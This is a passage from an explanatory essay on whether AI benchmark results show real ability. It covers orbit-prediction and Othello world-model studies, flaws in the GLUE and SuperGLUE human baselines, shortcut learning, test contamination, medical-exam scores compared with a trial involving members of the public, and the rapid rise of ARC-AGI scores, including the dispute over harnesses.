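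They also ran a small test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

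The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit model a foundation model, a term for large models trained on broad data for many uses. The objection is reasonable, and the experiment can't establish what a model learns from the whole internet, but it does show that a model can predict almost perfectly without being able to apply the underlying law.

### Replies to the orbit experiment

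Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the original experiment represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the model therefore represented neighbouring intervals as no more closely related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only a rough map of space, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

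They trained new models on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some random noise so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time between them is short. They then tested how well linear probes could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from each model's activations:

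| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The model given two positions computed something very close to Newton's force. The model given 100 mainly fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, and predicted better because predictions from a long stretch of orbit are less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction score would have picked the one that represented the force less accurately. The researchers limited the model to two positions because they already knew the law, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would find an unknown law unaided.

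Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and argued that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. The fine-tuning data came only from systems whose star had the mass of our sun. Training on this narrow set weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance.

A linear probe on the unchanged model's activations predicted forces that had a 0.91 correlation with the true forces on systems outside the training range. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A formula fitted to the probe's predictions contained Newton's 1/r² plus an extra term, so the model had at best an approximate version of the law.

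Internò and colleagues showed that the activations contain information about the force, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model uses such information when it learns a related task. Vafa's team prefer their test because people adapt these models to new tasks, and because a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. The Othello interventions addressed that second concern directly. The reply still matters in practice, because a poor result after fine-tuning may be partly due to the fine-tuning itself. When Internò's team retrained only the model's last layer, the correlation was 0.65.

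The most recent follow-up supports part of the original finding. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on a much smaller set of orbits and fine-tuned each with 25 force values per orbit. They scored the predicted direction of the force on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement on average. The ordinary next-token model scored 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star, with extra training on how each body's representation changes over time, scored 0.544, the best of the nine versions, although a different one predicted ordinary orbits most accurately. These force scores come from a single training run of each version, so the ranking could change.

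### What the prediction task requires

Othello-GPT and the orbit model both predicted extremely well, but the evidence for a general model is much stronger for Othello, probably because such a model improves prediction more there. There are too many possible Othello games to memorise, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the tiles, so keeping track of the board lowers the loss. Vafa's team left out the planets' pull on one another, so each simulated planet followed an almost perfect ellipse. A model could predict these orbits by continuing the curve, and learning about forces would have lowered its loss very little.

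The same explanation fits a result from Vafa's own Othello experiments. The researchers took a model that predicted legal moves and fine-tuned it to reproduce the whole board. It often got some tiles wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, and less of the information it didn't need for that task.

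This partial knowledge still helped with another task. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which colour had more tiles on the board. A network trained from scratch was right 75 percent of the time, while one of the same design that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time. Yet the earlier training hadn't improved this design at all on the team's measures of whether a model generalises according to the board. A model can evidently do poorly on those measures and still have learned something that helps with new tasks.

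Better prediction can therefore come from averaging away people's mistakes, tracking the real state of a game or fitting a curve, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. This matters for step 2 of the inference because some of these methods carry over to new tasks much better than others. An astronomer could rely on Vafa's orbit model to predict a planet's position next month, but an engineer who adapted it to calculate the force on a spacecraft could get a badly wrong answer despite the R² of 0.9999.

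## Language tests and medical exams

Researchers measure how well a model understands English by setting it many small tasks and averaging the scores, because English, unlike chess or Othello, has no rulebook to check the model against. In 2019 and 2020, language models passed the human baseline on the two best-known collections of these tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Later models got close to full marks on medical licensing exams.

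### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks into one benchmark. One task asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and another asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Wang's team wanted to reward models that apply general knowledge of language across tasks, so they included some tasks with few training examples.

The best average score at launch was 70. Google then released BERT, a model pretrained to fill in missing words, and researchers fine-tuned copies of it on the training examples that came with each task. BERT scored about 80, and a model built on it reached 83.9 by May 2019. That month Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, published a human score of 87.1. A newer model passed the human score about six weeks later, reaching 88.4 by early July, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in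 *SuperGLUE*.

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Its designers chose eight tasks that were too hard for the models of the day but that most college-educated English speakers could solve, with answers that a program could score. The human average was 89.8 and their best model scored 71.5, a gap they expected to be hard to close. It closed about a year and a half later, on 29 December 2020, when Microsoft's DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9.

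The table compares the two scores task by task, using the figures in *DeBERTa* (2020). Where a task is scored in two ways, the table gives the average of the two results, as in the official score.

| Task | What it asks | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Decide whether a text implies a claim made inside it | 97.4 | 96.1 |
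| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer about a paragraph true or false | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning twice | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 95.9 |

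DeBERTa scored higher than people on three tasks and lower on five. Its lead in the average depended on MultiRC, without which people would have led by 1.2 points.

Whether DeBERTa beats people also depends on how its scores are averaged. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divided each score of a slightly stronger version of DeBERTa by the human score and averaged the ratios, including two diagnostic tests that the official average omits. The model scored about 1 percent below people. Without those two tests, it scored about 1 percent above them.

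Microsoft's researchers called the result a milestone towards general AI, but they also wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. They pointed out that people can combine what they know from different tasks to solve a new one after little or no demonstration. DeBERTa had trained on examples of the tasks it was tested on. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field from Stanford University, added that outscoring people on average did not mean outscoring them on every task, and that SuperGLUE might soon need a harder replacement.

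### Where the human scores came from

The human baseline for GLUE came from paid online workers. They read short instructions, practised on 20 examples and then labelled up to 500 test items per task. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority answer counted as the human one. Nangia and Bowman called the resulting score conservative with good reason, since an earlier group of doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 on the grammar task, compared with 66.4 for the online workers.

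The models had many more training examples than the workers. For the Quora task, BERT trained on 364,000 labelled pairs of questions and beat the workers easily. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions that matched the official labels, so BERT had probably learned, in part, how this particular dataset's labels separated "same" from "different". When they limited BERT to at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5, and it did worse than people on the Quora task.

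*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports more problems of this kind in the SuperGLUE baselines for NLU, or natural language understanding. On almost every task, models answered the whole test and people answered only a sample. For BoolQ, the sample was 100 questions out of more than 3,000. A random sample of that size favors neither side, but it is imprecise. If people's true accuracy is 89 percent, chance alone will often move their score on 100 questions by three points in either direction, which is twice DeBERTa's lead on that task.

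Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's own team organised, and nobody reported the pay for MultiRC. Low pay may have produced careless answers. The answer keys also contained mistakes. One item about what changes an object's motion marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A person who understands the paragraph will be marked wrong on one of them. A model can do better if it has learned an accidental pattern in the labels.

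That item has the same format as MultiRC, the task that put DeBERTa ahead of humans. MultiRC's human score came from the votes of four people on 166 items. The first "superhuman" result on SuperGLUE therefore depended on a task with one of the least trustworthy human baselines.

Some of the flaws helped the humans, though. On most tasks, the models were compared with the majority vote of a small group, which removes many individual mistakes, as it did for the weak chess players. Declerck and colleagues rightly conclude that there is no real evidence that the models were better than humans at understanding language, and that nobody could claim the opposite without a fairer comparison.

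When ChatGPT became popular, researchers ran it on the same SuperGLUE tasks without fine-tuning. It scored 58 on COPA, where the best specialised models scored 99, and it was also below the human baseline on BoolQ. Yet millions of people found uses for ChatGPT, while a model fine-tuned for SuperGLUE could do little else. Ranking the two by their SuperGLUE scores would have misjudged which was closer to doing people's work.

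### The judge and the actor

Language tests can also allow shortcuts, as Mitchell noted. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied them with a task that GLUE includes, in which a model gets two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second. For example:

- First sentence: The judge was paid by the actor.
- Second sentence: The actor paid the judge.

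The answer is yes. A reader gets it by working out who paid whom. But a model could get it from a much simpler rule, which is to answer yes whenever all the important words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Now swap two words:

- First sentence: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Second sentence: The actor paid the judge.

The words are the same, so the simple rule still gives yes, but the right answer is no.

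McCoy's team found that the rule gave the right answer in 2,158 training examples and the wrong one in 261. A model could account for about half of the exceptions by noticing the word "not". The training examples therefore did little to make a model learn anything better than the rule.

The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs to test what the models had learned. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. BERT had scored 84 percent on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, it was almost always right when the rule was right, but scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing when the rule was wrong. It scored zero on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

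People also found the new pairs harder, but in a different way. Online workers averaged 76 percent and three linguists averaged 97 percent. The workers made about as many mistakes on pairs that fit the rule as on pairs that broke it, so they were evidently not using the rule.

The researchers then added 30,000 similar pairs to BERT's training data, an increase of about 8 percent, and it did very well on the new test. The improvement partly carried over to kinds of sentence it hadn't trained on. Its score on the ordinary test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, so the benchmark barely distinguished a version of BERT that confused payer and payee from one that mostly didn't.

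Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, and it is one way step 2 of the inference can fail. The experiment shows that a developer needs a different kind of test to find shortcuts, because more questions of the original kind will contain the same ones. It doesn't show that neural networks can't learn who paid whom, since BERT is old and small by current standards and the remedy worked.

### Answers in the training data

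A model can also get a question right because the question appeared in its training. Declerck's team cite a model that had to answer factual questions from memory on a test called WebQuestions. It was right 76 percent of the time when the question had also appeared in its training examples, and less than 2 percent of the time when neither the question nor the answer had. The unfamiliar questions may also have been harder in other ways, but that can hardly explain a drop this large.

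That overlap was within one small dataset, where anyone could check for it. Researchers call it *test-data contamination* when a public benchmark ends up in a model's pretraining text. Outsiders usually can't check for this because companies keep that text secret.

GLUE and SuperGLUE kept their test answers secret, and SuperGLUE limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month. This makes it hard to copy answers, but it doesn't remove shortcuts that the training examples share with the secret test. Models scored above the human baselines despite these measures.

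Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for a general pattern in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its five best models have scores too close to separate and near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly how much that difference could vary by chance. S is 1 when the two scores are equal and close to 0 when they differ by much more than SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

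That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model gets 90 percent on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 88. Treating the test as 100 questions long gives a saturation index of about 0.8, which is high, while using all 10,000 gives practically zero. When the team recalculated the index using the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category out of five. So the evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others is much stronger than the evidence that nearly half of them are saturated.

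Benchmarks that kept their test data private were no less saturated than public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference. Saturation here also means only that the best models have similar scores. Models can all score high on a private test because they have improved, and those scores may still measure ability more accurately than scores on a public test. A benchmark's age predicted saturation better, though the trend with age alone was small enough to be due to chance. Tests written by experts were less saturated than tests of similar age written by online workers.

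The index measures saturation without using human scores, so it does not show whether models have reached the human level. Five models can get stuck together at 40 percent, or they can all pass the human baseline and remain easy to tell apart.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

Shortcuts and leaked answers would be less worrying if they affected only a few famous tests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks in bulk, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the articles that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones. They divided the remaining 522 among 29 expert reviewers, who rejected some more and answered 21 questions about each of the 445 left.

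The questions covered what each benchmark was meant to measure (such as mathematical reasoning), the task used to measure it (such as school word problems), and how the answers were scored. Construct validity can fail at any of these points.

About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but experts dispute almost half of those definitions. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used a complete real-life task. About 27 percent used at least some questions chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. Choosing questions this way can distort a test without its users noticing. For instance, an exam that forbids calculators has numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model does with awkward numbers.

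Only 16 percent of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most gave readers no way to tell an improvement from luck. Only 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and about a third included a human baseline.

These counts are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers judged the same article, their agreement was only moderate, about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every company reports, and it stops at 2024. But the result fits what happened with GLUE and SuperGLUE, which were built more carefully than most benchmarks. Faulty answer keys also persist, for example in programming tests.

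### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

One reply is that benchmarks have worked despite these problems. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The best-known case is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat every other program on it by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks, which was the right choice despite the flaws in ImageNet's labels.

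Hardt's explanation is that a benchmark's ranking of models is more dependable than the scores themselves. In 2019 researchers collected a new set of test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed, so someone who had used the old test to choose a model would still have chosen well.

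This means that much of step 1 still holds. If newer models keep beating older ones under the same conditions, they are probably better at something, even when the exact percentages are wrong. This is also why developers keep using tests they know are flawed.

Hardt's argument doesn't support the comparison with people. Suppose a shortcut adds ten points to every model's score. The models stay in the same order, so the benchmark is as useful as before for choosing among them. But people don't use the shortcut, so models can pass the human baseline without being better than people at the task. The claim that models have overtaken humans depends on the scores being accurate, which Hardt doesn't defend.

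Even the ranking is reliable only if the benchmark's flaws affect all the models about equally. If a company's training data happened to include the test, its model would rank too high. The ranking also applies only to the kind of task the benchmark tests, as the comparison between ChatGPT and the specialised SuperGLUE models showed.

### From the exam to the patient

Medical licensing exams look like stronger evidence than GLUE. Experts write them, they test knowledge that matters, and passing is evidence of a person's competence. Models improved quickly. On a large collection of questions in the style of the American exam, Google's Med-PaLM got about two-thirds right in late 2022, and its successor got more than 86 percent a few months later. Scores have since come close to the maximum.

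A typical medical exam question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers several answers. Someone has already asked the patient the right questions, left out most of the irrelevant details and written the rest in medical language. Human candidates also have to learn to do this themselves, and medical schools and hospitals watch them do it. A model that passes the exam has not gone through those checks.

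In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), Oxford researchers tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the case themselves. The trial appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in *Nature Medicine*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each giving a person's symptoms and history. The 1,298 participants, members of the British public, had to imagine being in that situation, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

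The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used language models, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3 and one with Cohere's Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever its members would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the group without a model.

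Many participants left out details that the model needed, often because they didn't know which ones mattered. They also failed to pick the right suggestion out of several, since the models mentioned a relevant condition in many more conversations than the participants did in their final answers. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

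The usual tests of medical knowledge did not predict these failures, and neither did conversations with patients simulated by another language model. A developer who relied on either before releasing a medical chatbot would have been too optimistic.

Finding out what is wrong from someone who doesn't know what to mention is a large part of a doctor's job, so the failure can't be blamed only on the participants, even though the models knew the answers. A stronger objection is that the trial had no group who talked to a doctor, so it doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done. The participants were also acting out an illness, and people who are really ill might describe it more fully. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but measuring how much that helps would take another trial with real users.

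Other trials are more favourable to the models. In an American trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without the help of GPT-4. The doctors scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. As in the Oxford trial, giving people a model wasn't enough to get its knowledge into their answers. Because the cases were written, though, nobody had to question a patient.

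The combination worked better in heart medicine. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. Their assessments had fewer errors overall than those of cardiologists working without it, and evaluators preferred them. The cardiologists reported that 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant *hallucinations*, statements with no basis in the case. One response included a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't clearly in the scan report. The cardiologists usually caught such errors, and AMIE tended to correct them when asked.

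A member of the public couldn't have caught them, which may explain much of the difference between this result and Oxford's. The cardiologists knew what a scan report should contain and which of AMIE's suggestions to ignore. The trial didn't test AMIE without supervision, and its researchers think it is too early to use such models that way. They also note that little evidence of this quality exists. Researchers published more than 500 observational papers on language models in medicine in 2024, but a review in 2025 found no randomised trial in cardiology.

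## ARC puzzles, a test designed to resist practice

Keeping the answers to a test secret doesn't stop a model from practising on similar questions. François Chollet, who objected in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, therefore designed ARC so that every puzzle has its own rule. Language models failed at it for years, and people who doubted that such models could adapt to anything new often cited those failures. Models have since reached high scores on it and on both of its successors.

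### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, but it needed millions of games to reach that level. Someone who learns a card game from a short explanation and two practice hands will play worse than a program that trained on it for a week, but will probably learn the next game much faster.

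Chollet turned this idea into a formula. If one leaves out the weights he gave to different tasks, it is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge a system starts with. E is the experience it gets while learning the task. GD is generalisation difficulty, which is high when the test situations differ a lot from the ones in that experience. A system does well on this measure if it becomes competent in unfamiliar situations after little practice.

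A high score that comes from practice is therefore little evidence that a model can learn new tasks. If developers train a model on a million puzzles like those in the test, its experience (E) goes up and the generalization difficulty (GD) goes down. The model may then score very well, but the developers might need another million examples for the next kind of task. This matters for open-ended work, where a new employee often has to learn the job from a few examples.

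Nobody can apply the formula to a real language model, because nobody knows how much of its training text is relevant to a given task. The formula may also be incomplete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built on Chollet's definition may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

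### A puzzle and a game

Chollet called his benchmark the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task usually has two to six pairs of grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

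Here is a small invented puzzle of this kind. The letters stand for red, green and blue, and the dots are empty cells.

```
          Example 1                      Example 2
   Input         Output           Input         Output
 . R . . .     . . . . .        G G . B .     G G . . .
 . R . B .     . . . B .        G G . B .     G G . . .
 . . . B B     . . . B B        . . . . .     . . . . .
 G . . . .     . . . . .        B B B . B     . . . . .
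```

   New input
 G G . R R
 . . . . R
 G G . . R
 . . . G .
```

The rule is to keep the largest connected shape and delete everything else, so the answer has only the four red cells. The first example also fits the rule "keep the most common colour", but the second doesn't, because blue is the most common colour there and it disappears.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a 64 by 64 grid of numbers at each step, each number standing for one of 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions. The model is not told the rules or the goal.

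One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze. A player might press a key, see one block move and conclude that they control it. More key presses show which colours are walls. The player still has to guess what finishes the level, perhaps by trying to reach a block that looks like an exit. The game also has guards and moving patrols, so a safe route may stop being safe. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the games generally add something new at each level. Anyone can try the public games on the website of ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

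An early version of ARC-AGI-3 counted completed levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, which left a lot of room for trying things at random. The final version scores each level as

(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A score of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 30 percent of the games. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

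The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it as the median result among people who completed the level, which is easier to match. ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Each game was finished by at least some people, but a typical person might not finish them all.

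### How quickly the scores rose

On the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. It was one of the early models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and its training data included ARC's public practice puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

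ARC-AGI-1 resisted practice less well than Chollet had hoped. ARC Prize concluded after its 2024 contest that a large fraction of the puzzles were of little use for measuring general intelligence, because simple search methods could solve them. Cognizant's researchers later trained a model with only 75 million parameters on only ARC data. Training it and producing the answers took just over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76 percent of the public test puzzles. That is close to o3's first score, though on a different set of puzzles. The model can't write a sentence, and it solved only about 17 percent of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2.

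ARC-AGI-2 did better for a while. The average person in ARC Prize's tests solved about 60 percent of the puzzles, while o3 solved about 3 percent in May 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported a winning contest score of 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the startup Poetiq got 75 percent on the public puzzles for less than $8 each by adding its own software to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 percent in July 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25 percent, according to results ARC Prize published on 4 December. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), her team's press release, says that her system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

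Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table shows results on games that ARC Prize keeps hidden from the public. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the same announcement.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
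| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the better of its two harnesses, and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact notation that it made up for each game, recording where things were and which moves to make next.

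Models still cost more than human players. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, so the hidden set that Astra played has at most 110. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or at least $171 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Model costs fall quickly, though, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that they differ by more than a thousandfold among systems with similar scores.

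### The dispute over the harness

A game can take hundreds of moves, and a language model retains only what the software around it, called a harness, passes along. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model writes itself notes and gets them back at the next move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Astra's score differs by 37 points between the two harnesses.

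The argument started in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness. Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's memory features switched on. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3 percent, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared with Sol's official 7.8 percent and Opus 5's 30.2 percent. That comparison may have mixed scores from two sets of games. Zeng and colleagues give Sol's score on the public games as 13.3 percent, and 38.3 percent is about triple that, consistent with OpenAI's title.

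Chollet replied that a harness is off limits if someone built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark into it. He accepted general features that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since published both kinds of score.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the result to the software around the model. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Other people's software has produced larger jumps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5 percent officially, but Zeng's team report 99 percent on the public games after they combined it with the newer Fable 5 in a harness called Schema. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened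 so far, and use it to plan.

Schema's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its makers reported it themselves and anyone can study the public games. Knowing a game in advance can matter a great deal. In an earlier test with researchers from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one, so most of the ability in that case came from the people who wrote that software.

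The Provider Adapter, by contrast, has no strategy for the games, and ARC Prize used it on hidden ones. It also makes the model's situation more like that of the human players, who remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. They had no notepad, but they didn't have to reconstruct their plans from a few written lines each time. The models themselves also improved a great deal, since better software can't explain why scores in the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent.

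The combination of a model and general-purpose software is the right thing to test when asking whether AI systems will overtake people, because that is what people will use. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. Its lower scores also point to a weakness in these models, which still do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to write down. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) goes further and treats the interface as part of the test, so that removing the pictures from an ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, creates a new test. On that view, Astra's two scores come from different tests, so neither is its true score.

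### Practice on games of the same kind

Hidden games stop a model from memorising solutions, but developers can still train it on games of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already warned that models' scores depended on how well their training covered a subject, and that this created new forms of contamination.

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and hasn't explained the model's large gain on the test. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, where it improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common elements, before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that genre of game, but his test can't show what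 data Anthropic used.

Under Chollet's formula, the number of actions a player takes isn't enough to determine how efficiently the player learns. That number reflects experience inside the game, but the formula also includes whatever prepared the player beforehand. A model trained on 100,000 similar games might need few actions in the next one and still be an inefficient learner. Many of the human players have probably had practice too, from years of playing video games. Outsiders could judge a model's learning efficiency much better if companies disclosed how many such games their models had trained on.

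Even so, the models worked out rules and goals that nobody had given them, in games they hadn't played. A system that could only repeat its training would have failed. The results are strong evidence that language models can adapt to some new tasks, though the Witness results suggest that they adapt less well as the games become less familiar.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Some people accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by naming a new task that supposedly requires real intelligence each time a model does the last one. ARC can look like an example. Five years passed between the release of ARC-AGI-1 and o3's result. Models took 16 months from release to reach 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to reach 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, if one accepts the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

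The accusation is partly unfair. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it makes no such claim for Astra. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. The test can still be worth running if passing it is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

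But a sceptic who replaces a test that models have beaten should also become less confident. *ARC Prize 2025* described ARC-AGI-3 as requiring exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. Now that models do well on it, either they have these abilities, at least in small games, or the test didn't require them. The first conclusion should change a sceptic's mind about the models, and the second about how well anyone can design such tests. Forecasts should also be checked against results. In July, when the best score was 7.8 percent, Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and forecast saturation by the end of the year. This was right for the Provider Adapter but too optimistic for the standard harness.

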